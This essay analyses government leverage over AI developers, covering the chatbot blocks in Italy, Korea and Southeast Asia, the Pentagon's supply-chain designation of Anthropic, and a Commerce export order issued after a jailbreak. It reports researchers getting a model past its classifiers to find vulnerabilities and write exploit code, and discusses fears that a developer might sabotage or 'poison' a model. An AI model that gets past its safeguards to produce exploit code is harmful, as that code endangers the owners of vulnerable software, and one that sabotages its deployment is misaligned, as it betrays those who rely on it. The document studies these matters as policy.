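A user of a blocked service loses the difference in value between it and the best replacement. For a social network, most of that difference comes from the other people who use it. Suppose someone values a network at 2 for its features and at 1 for each of 30 friends who use it, so 32 in all. A rival network with slightly better features and none of the friends is worth 3, so this person loses 29 if the first network is blocked. Suppose a chatbot is also worth 32 to this person and the next best chatbot is worth 30. If the first chatbot is blocked, the person loses 2, plus the effort of switching, and can switch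 without anyone else having to.

Users lose a little less when a whole country is blocked from a social network, because everyone there has to leave at once. If half of the friends open accounts on the same rival, that rival is worth 18 and the loss falls to 14. Some Brazilians moved to Threads and Bluesky this way in 2024, but they had to agree on where to go, and their contacts abroad were still on X.

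The position reverses when the block ends. X users have a reason to return if their friends do too, but chatbot users have no such reason. Suppose switching chatbots takes effort worth 5, which includes moving saved work and learning what the new model is good at. Before the block, that effort would have kept a user with the first chatbot even if the rival had been slightly better. The block forces the user to switch anyway. Afterwards, even if the user finds the first chatbot better by 2, going back would take another 5 of effort, so the user stays with the rival.

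If this is right, a government risks less anger when it blocks a chatbot than when it blocks a social network, and the developer may lose customers for good. Both effects would strengthen the government's position, but it is hard to say by how much. Nobody seems to have tracked whether Italians who tried another chatbot in April 2023 stayed with it, and the jump in VPN searches suggests that many wanted ChatGPT back instead of a replacement. There were few good replacements. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky also mention Claude and Google's Bard, but Google had not yet opened Bard to Italians. The ban did OpenAI little visible harm worldwide, since ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

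The Grok blocks show more directly how governments see the difference. Indonesia and Malaysia could have blocked all of X, where the images were spreading. Ashri cites an estimate of 25.2 million X accounts in Indonesia, more than the number of users Brazil cut off. But Malaysia's communications minister said the restriction applied only to Grok, Bernama (2026) reported. Both governments could pressure Musk's companies without separating people from their contacts. Indonesia's block may still have affected X, because many users complained afterwards that direct messages had stopped working.

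Firms that have built a model into their work find it much harder to switch. Their software sends requests to one model, and their engineers have adjusted the wording of those requests until the answers are reliable enough to use. Another model responds differently to the same wording, so the firm has to test everything again and perhaps have its lawyers and security staff approve a new supplier. In the invented example, the effort of switching might be 500 instead of 5.

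The second expectation could hold more strongly for these customers than it did for X. They would lose money from the first day, and firms are better than individuals at getting a minister's attention. A long block would also hurt the developer, because a firm that has rebuilt its systems around a competitor has little reason to switch back. Firms can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, which weakens both effects.

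None of the six suspensions cut a country's banks or software companies off from a model they had built their systems around. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italians, but Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working. South Korea let existing users keep using DeepSeek, and the Southeast Asian governments were concerned with images that ordinary users made. Italian developers complained online that they had lost a tool they used every day, but there is no evidence that this influenced the Garante. A block that disrupted banks or software companies in this way would put far more pressure on the government that ordered it.

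### Ways around a block

The simplest way to block a website is to tell internet providers to stop translating its name into the numerical address of its server when someone types it in. A user can get past this by choosing another lookup service, such as the free ones that Google and Cloudflare run. A VPN also gets past stricter blocks, because the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. It can even get past a block imposed by the developer itself, as in Italy, if the developer judges where users are only by their internet address.

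Removing an app from a country's stores stops new users from downloading it there, but it doesn't affect copies already on people's phones or access through a website. In both DeepSeek cases, anyone with a browser could still reach the chatbot after the app was removed. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can offer the same models under other names.

A model inside another product is even harder to block. The user's question goes first to that product's servers, which pass it to the model. A provider that blocks the developer's website sees only traffic to the other product, which it hasn't been told to block. This happened in Malaysia, where internet providers had blocked Grok's own app and site. TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) describes a test in which Grok still answered inside X, both in the app and in a browser. TRP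 attributed this to a VPN or a different lookup service, partly because Grok gave that explanation. But a chatbot is an unreliable source on how its user is connected, and the simpler explanation is that Malaysia had not blocked X.

Two days after Indonesia's block began, a Kompas reporter could still get answers from Grok on its own website and inside X, though by then only paying subscribers could use the image tools freely. The ministry had not said which parts of Grok its order covered. So people in both countries could still use Grok on X, where the images were circulating.

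These gaps reduce a developer's losses as well as its users'. They probably help individuals more than firms, because many companies forbid VPNs on their machines, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note. A block may therefore be most effective against the paying business customers a developer most wants to keep, even if students and hobbyists get around it within an hour. A developer can also impose the block itself, as OpenAI did in Italy. It can check payment details and account histories as well as internet addresses, so it can enforce a ban more tightly than any internet provider.

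Blocking one chatbot also does less to stop the abuse when people can use others for the same purpose. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads an Indonesian group that fights misinformation, supported the Grok block but told Kompas that research had found 19 other AI apps for producing nude images. Musk complained that Gemini and ChatGPT could also put people in bikinis. When Kompas tried it, ChatGPT objected to the request, but Gemini carried it out.

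### Strong leverage or cheap demands?

In five of the six suspensions the company made some concession, and four of those five suspensions ended within a month. Governments appear to have done better here than with platforms, but a quick concession shows only that the demand was less of a burden to the company than the block. Even a very weak block would have been enough if the demand was almost no burden.

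Most of the companies' concessions were easy to make. OpenAI wrote a notice, built a form and added a question about age. DeepSeek rewrote a policy and stopped sending prompts to one firm. The restrictions on Grok removed a feature that some people wanted, but by mid-January that feature was also bringing xAI investigations and terrible publicity.

The timing makes it hard to argue that blocking Grok achieved much. X announced on January 14 that it would stop Grok from undressing images of real people. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the change as a response to a global backlash. The Philippines banned Grok two days later, so its ban can't have caused the change. The United Kingdom had not blocked Grok, but its communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. On January 15, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures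 and kept the investigation open. Indonesia and Malaysia acted before the announcement, but so did French officials, who said they would investigate, and US senators, who asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would have hurt X in every country, and the threat of it probably put more pressure on X than the loss of Grok's Malaysian users did.

The best evidence that blocking achieved something extra comes from Malaysia. Before the block, X answered the regulator's letters with descriptions of its reporting system. Ten days after the block began, X's representatives met the ministry and the regulator and assured them that Grok would comply with Malaysian law. Indonesia kept its block for more than two weeks after X announced the new limits, and obtained a written plan. Both governments got X's attention and some promises they could hold it to, but it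 is less clear that they got a different version of Grok from the one Britons were using.

Those promises are also harder to check than the ones X made in Brazil. Anyone could check whether X had taken down nine accounts by trying to open them. A chatbot's safeguard may block an obvious request but allow the same request in different words, so an inspector has to try many versions. The developer can also change the model on its servers the day after an inspection. South Korea's commission investigated how DeepSeek handled data before letting downloads resume, but the three governments that blocked Grok relied largely on what X and xAI told them. A company gives up even less when nobody properly tests its concession.

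The Garante's objection to the mass collection of personal data would have been the hardest for OpenAI to satisfy, because OpenAI had already trained its models on that data and could not easily remove it from them. Yet the authority let ChatGPT return after 27 days without resolving this objection, which it pursued in the investigation that ended in the annulled fine. No government in these six cases kept a chatbot offline until its developer retrained a model.

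## Does a government that relies on a model lose power over its maker?

The governments that suspended ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok were regulating products that other people used. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, had itself been using Anthropic's models for about two years when the two quarreled in early 2026. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic instead of accepting its terms, even though this kind of reliance should help the company by leaving the government with a poor alternative to a deal.

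### From customer to opponent

Anthropic sued the government in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute. The two sides agree on most of it. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

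Anthropic attached conditions to this work. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike on its own.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

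Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

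Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses and threatened it with two different penalties.

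One was a supply-chain risk designation, which would cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. The other was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies prioritize defense orders. Hegseth said the Pentagon might use the act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

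Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on X. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no legal basis. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day.

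Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since a company that the country cannot do without is unlikely to be a saboteur. But both threats were ways to make refusal worse for Anthropic. Exclusion would have lost it customers, and compulsion would have taken away its control over how the military used Claude. A government can also both need a supplier and fear it, because whoever depends most on a product suffers most if the supplier withholds it. That explains a fear that Anthropic would refuse to help, but the government made the more serious accusation that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own models.

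Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic, although compelling it would have kept Claude available. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems, so an order overriding them might have been enough for the models already in use. The next model would have been harder to get by compulsion, because the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's own engineers, as the FBI needed Apple's when it wanted new software, and would then have had to trust what they built under protest.

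### How much did the Pentagon need Claude?

Trump gave the Pentagon and other departments that used Anthropic's products six months to phase them out. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that time. The departments would have needed neither the six months nor the threat if they could have replaced Claude immediately. If the Pentagon really feared sabotage, keeping Claude in its systems until the fall was a strange risk.

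The phase-out also shows that the government's reliance on Claude had limits. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Claude from all systems, so officials expected to manage without it by about September 1. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. These agencies may have used Claude mostly for office work that other models could do, whereas defense contractors had built it into products they sold to the government.

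Negotiations continued after Hegseth had signed the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memorandum. The email shows that the Pentagon still wanted Claude if it could get better terms. But the Pentagon may also have hoped that the designation would frighten Anthropic into conceding the last few points, which makes the email weaker evidence of reliance.

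Some agencies soon wanted Anthropic's next model too. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA started using Mythos around that time. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so if the reports are right, one part of the Pentagon was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old ones.

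Anthropic had not announced Mythos when Hegseth signed the designation. A leading developer's power over a government may therefore come less from the model the government already uses, which it can replace in months, than from the prospect of a better one that nobody else sells. Even that advantage did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's order in June.

There is also evidence that the Pentagon could find substitutes. Hegseth's remark about other vendors is weak support for this, because any buyer in a negotiation will claim to have other offers. OpenAI's contract is stronger evidence, because OpenAI announced it within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon had probably already prepared an alternative, though not necessarily an equally good one.

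OpenAI may not have accepted every Pentagon term either. In a staff memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, though he may have been right that the layer was worthless. But if the Pentagon agreed to any such layer, it was willing to give one supplier at least the appearance of limits while punishing another for insisting on them.

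This evidence suggests that the Pentagon could replace Claude, but slowly and at some cost. That would explain why it negotiated for three months, but not why it did more than change suppliers. When the FBI found another way into the San Bernardino phone, it dropped its case against Apple. The Pentagon designated Anthropic even though it had found another supplier and Anthropic had offered to help with the move.

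### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws, as explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic could challenge the designation under one law in an ordinary federal court, and chose one in California, but Congress had assigned challenges under the other law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results within a month.

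| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress enacted for defense purchasing after a 2010 review of cyber threats | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
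| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2-1 |

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's narrower definition, because that law is about hidden attacks and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not contest this, but argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

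She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The law allows a designation only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the Pentagon did not discuss any in its records. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

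Lin concluded that the government had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, and that this violated the First Amendment. Michael's own memorandum supports this, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else.

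In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the second designation. The majority began with the broader wording of the 2018 law. According to CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk even if it acts openly and means well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but holding that its motives do not matter.

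The majority then gave two reasons to think Claude might fail the military when it was needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. In the majority's view, the risk remained even though Anthropic cannot change an installed model, because the military will need newer versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's remark that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

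Both incidents look minor in Lin's findings. The refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other dispute, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's role in an operation that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

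The majority's point about training is harder to answer. A developer partly determines what its model will refuse, and a buyer can learn this only by testing, which may miss refusals that occur in unusual circumstances. But this is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. The argument therefore supports caution about all AI models but doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

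The two courts drew opposite conclusions about speech from the same sequence of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause. Lin observed that Anthropic's restrictions had also existed for two years without worrying anyone, and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the disagreement had reached the press.

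The dates cannot settle this, because Amodei issued Anthropic's final refusal and its sharpest public criticism in the same statement on February 26. The courts also judged somewhat different acts. Lin's ruling covered Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, both much harder to justify than a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how she read the narrower law.

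Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. According to CCIA, she objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a risk. She did not reach the free speech question because, in her view, the law did not authorize the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is almost certainly an error, since CCIA, Reason and Bot Mutiny all report that she thought it did not.

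On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would. Morse notes that in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

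For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies. In April, after the first emergency rulings, MeriTalk described much the same split, with defense contractors barred from using Claude in their Pentagon work but free to use it elsewhere.

### Why reliance can count against a supplier

A government that relies on a model has more to lose from a break with its maker, so it wants to keep that supplier. But it also has more to lose if the maker one day refuses to help, which makes it want to get rid of any supplier that might.

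Suppose a government uses a model in 10 systems. Replacing the model would cost 3 per system, or 30 in total. If the supplier withheld the model in a crisis, the government would lose 20 per system, or 200 in total. If officials see a 5% chance of this in each of the next five years, their expected loss is 5 × 0.05 × 200 = 50. This is more than the 30 needed to switch, so they should switch, provided the new supplier would never withhold its model.

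If the government uses the model in 100 systems instead of 10, replacing it costs 300 and the expected loss is 500, so switching is still the better choice. Greater reliance doesn't change the decision here because it raises both amounts in proportion. The decision depends on how much more likely the supplier is to refuse than its replacement. With 10 systems and a 1% chance of refusal a year, the expected loss is only 10, and the government should stay. The same is true if the current supplier's risk is 5% and the replacement's is 4%, since switching would again save only 10.

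A government that plans to rely more on a model should raise any doubts about its supplier early. If it plans to go from 10 systems to 100, switching suppliers would cost 30 now or 300 later. This may be why the Pentagon, after accepting Anthropic's restrictions for years, demanded their removal in fall 2025, when it was considering Claude for another platform.

The example also suggests why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals, but Anthropic had announced two uses that it would not permit, so it seemed more likely to refuse. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. A commander could hardly accept that during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

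The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access can put an operation at risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier, but a weaker reason to prefer a supplier that agrees to everything, because it may still object later, when its staff or customers learn what the military is doing. Anthropic had at least told the Pentagon its limits in advance.

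Threatening to withdraw is riskier for a company in Anthropic's position than it was for Meta in Australia or Canada. Meta could withdraw its service and let the government deal with angry users. A defense supplier that threatens to withdraw during a conflict confirms the fear that gave the government a reason to exclude it. Anthropic made no such threat, yet the government's case against it still included an executive's question about one operation. A supplier may therefore be unable to safely use the leverage that the government's reliance seems to give it.

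Reliance also helped the Pentagon in court. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The military's need for AI should strengthen the companies that sell it in a negotiation, but here it gave judges a reason not to intervene.

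The Pentagon's strongest threat was to Anthropic's business with other customers. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value, because they covered other agencies and frightened private firms. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, before Lin suspended the bans in March. Brazil's court had put similar pressure on X by freezing Starlink's accounts.

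Even so, neither side has made the other give way on the two restrictions. Anthropic still refuses to drop them, and the Pentagon has excluded Claude instead of accepting them. The government did better before the dispute became public, when Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in private talks. Anthropic got three months of negotiations and an orderly phase-out, and the Pentagon's reliance on Claude probably contributed to both.

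### Politics or structure?

Another administration might have handled the same disagreement differently. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. If this hostility drove the outcome, we can learn little from the dispute about how governments generally treat the developers they rely on.

The demand itself does not look especially political. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9 applied to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic in private for months before anyone insulted it in public. Most defense ministries would dislike a contract that lets a company limit lawful military operations, and might decline to renew it. Nobody in either court case said the Pentagon had to renew its contract.

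Politics better explains the severity of what followed. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, through which Anthropic could hardly endanger soldiers. The government announced the punishment on social media before it had prepared the legal justification. It also passed over the simplest solution, accepting Amodei's offer of a handover and buying from OpenAI.

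But a government with no political motive could also have had a reason to be harsh, because the few other companies that can supply models at this level were watching. Bot Mutiny reports Henderson's warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The Pentagon may see that as an advantage, since punishing one supplier could be worthwhile if the others then stop asking for conditions. Lin recognized this purpose when she described the measures as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic, but she treated it as evidence that they were unlawful.

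The judges' votes also do not show which of the two explanations is correct. Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, an appointee of the Republican president George H. W. Bush, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Courthouse News reports. The laws before the two courts also differed enough that judges with no political views might have reached different results.

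A clearer test would come if a company the administration likes refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. If the Pentagon quietly moved to another supplier, hostility to Anthropic would be the best explanation for the designation. If it excluded that company too, developers would have to expect a government that depends on their product to treat their freedom to refuse as a security problem.

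## Can a government order a model off the market?

After Brazil blocked X, the United States eventually imposed a tariff on Brazil. But on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models away from every customer worldwide. The order contradicts the expectation that a company's home state will protect it or stay out of its disputes. The Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic began as a dispute between a buyer and a seller, whereas the June order limited what Anthropic could sell to its other customers.

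### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so the company gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block answers that could help an attacker. The Miami Herald cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

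Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The government acted about a day later. Amazon both competes with Anthropic and supplies it, so officials had reason to check the report carefully.

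It is unclear how carefully officials evaluated the risks. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. At a congressional hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is responsible for such evaluations. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

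Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave either model to any "'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

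Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address can suggest where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its older models running. People had used VPNs to get around restrictions in Italy and Brazil, but a VPN could not help here because the models were unavailable everywhere.

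Two more letters ended the shutdown in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | Selected partners | Everyone |
| June 12 | Lutnick required a licence for any foreign person | Off | Off |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempted listed organizations and some foreign employees | Back for a set of US organizations | Off |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdrew the controls | Still limited to selected partners | Off until the next day |
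| July 1 | Anthropic restored access | Selected partners | Everyone |

The controls therefore lasted 18 days, but the public was without Fable 5 for nearly 19. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic. The organizations that regained Mythos 5 operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government gave priority to the more dangerous of the two models, probably because those organizations needed it for their own security.

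### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from the June 30 letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

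Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The company had argued from the start that the jailbreak did not justify a recall. In its later tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The company was testing its own product, but other researchers could repeat the tests if they had Amazon's report. If the results are right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from attackers.

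In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. Government testers would also get the model's safeguards, help from Anthropic's staff and substantial computing capacity. Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so much of this was not new. It had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it used a fair process set out in law.

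As with the chatbot suspensions, a quick agreement may therefore mean that the demands were easy to meet. Commerce got a stricter classifier and closer ties to a company it already worked with. None of the published terms covered the two uses of Claude that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon. But Anthropic resumed sales on terms that Lutnick could withdraw by sending another letter, and its commitment on future models extends his influence to models it has not yet built. That influence may matter more to the government than the new classifier.

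### Is using a model an export?

Export controls traditionally cover things that leave the country, such as machines, blueprints or software. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Claude, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. Lutnick's order therefore needed a legal basis for treating API access as an export, and he cited two provisions.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald, Commerce had never used this power before. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the controlled items for which Fable 5 or Mythos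 5 was necessary.

The other was Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the Act. It lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis. But the provision concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

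Is-informed letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce can also issue them quickly. Kessler told Congress that they do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that nobody had done such a review in this case.

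Even if both provisions covered the models, Commerce still had to show that access was an export. The rules treat some events inside the United States as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer, it has made a "deemed export" to Canada, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. But this applies only to a "release", in which the foreigner learns something about the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary users learn nothing of this kind, since they never see the weights, design or source code.

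Commerce's earlier statements support that view. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use. As Mayer Brown notes, the bill suggests that its sponsors think BIS does not already have that power.

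Commerce could argue that a model differs from ordinary cloud software because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. Enough access might then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also laboriously work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export under the rules. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation can be automated and may reveal more of what makes a model valuable.

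The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The user would certainly have received that answer. This argument could justify banning certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their help with essays and spreadsheets.

The order probably had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Someone who has the weights and the model's design has the model itself, so giving them to a foreign engineer is probably a release. Yet Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26, at least for Mythos 5, while the much more doubtful ban on ordinary users of Fable 5 stayed in force for four more days. That makes fear of leaked technology less likely to have been the main reason for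 the order.

### The customer that sued

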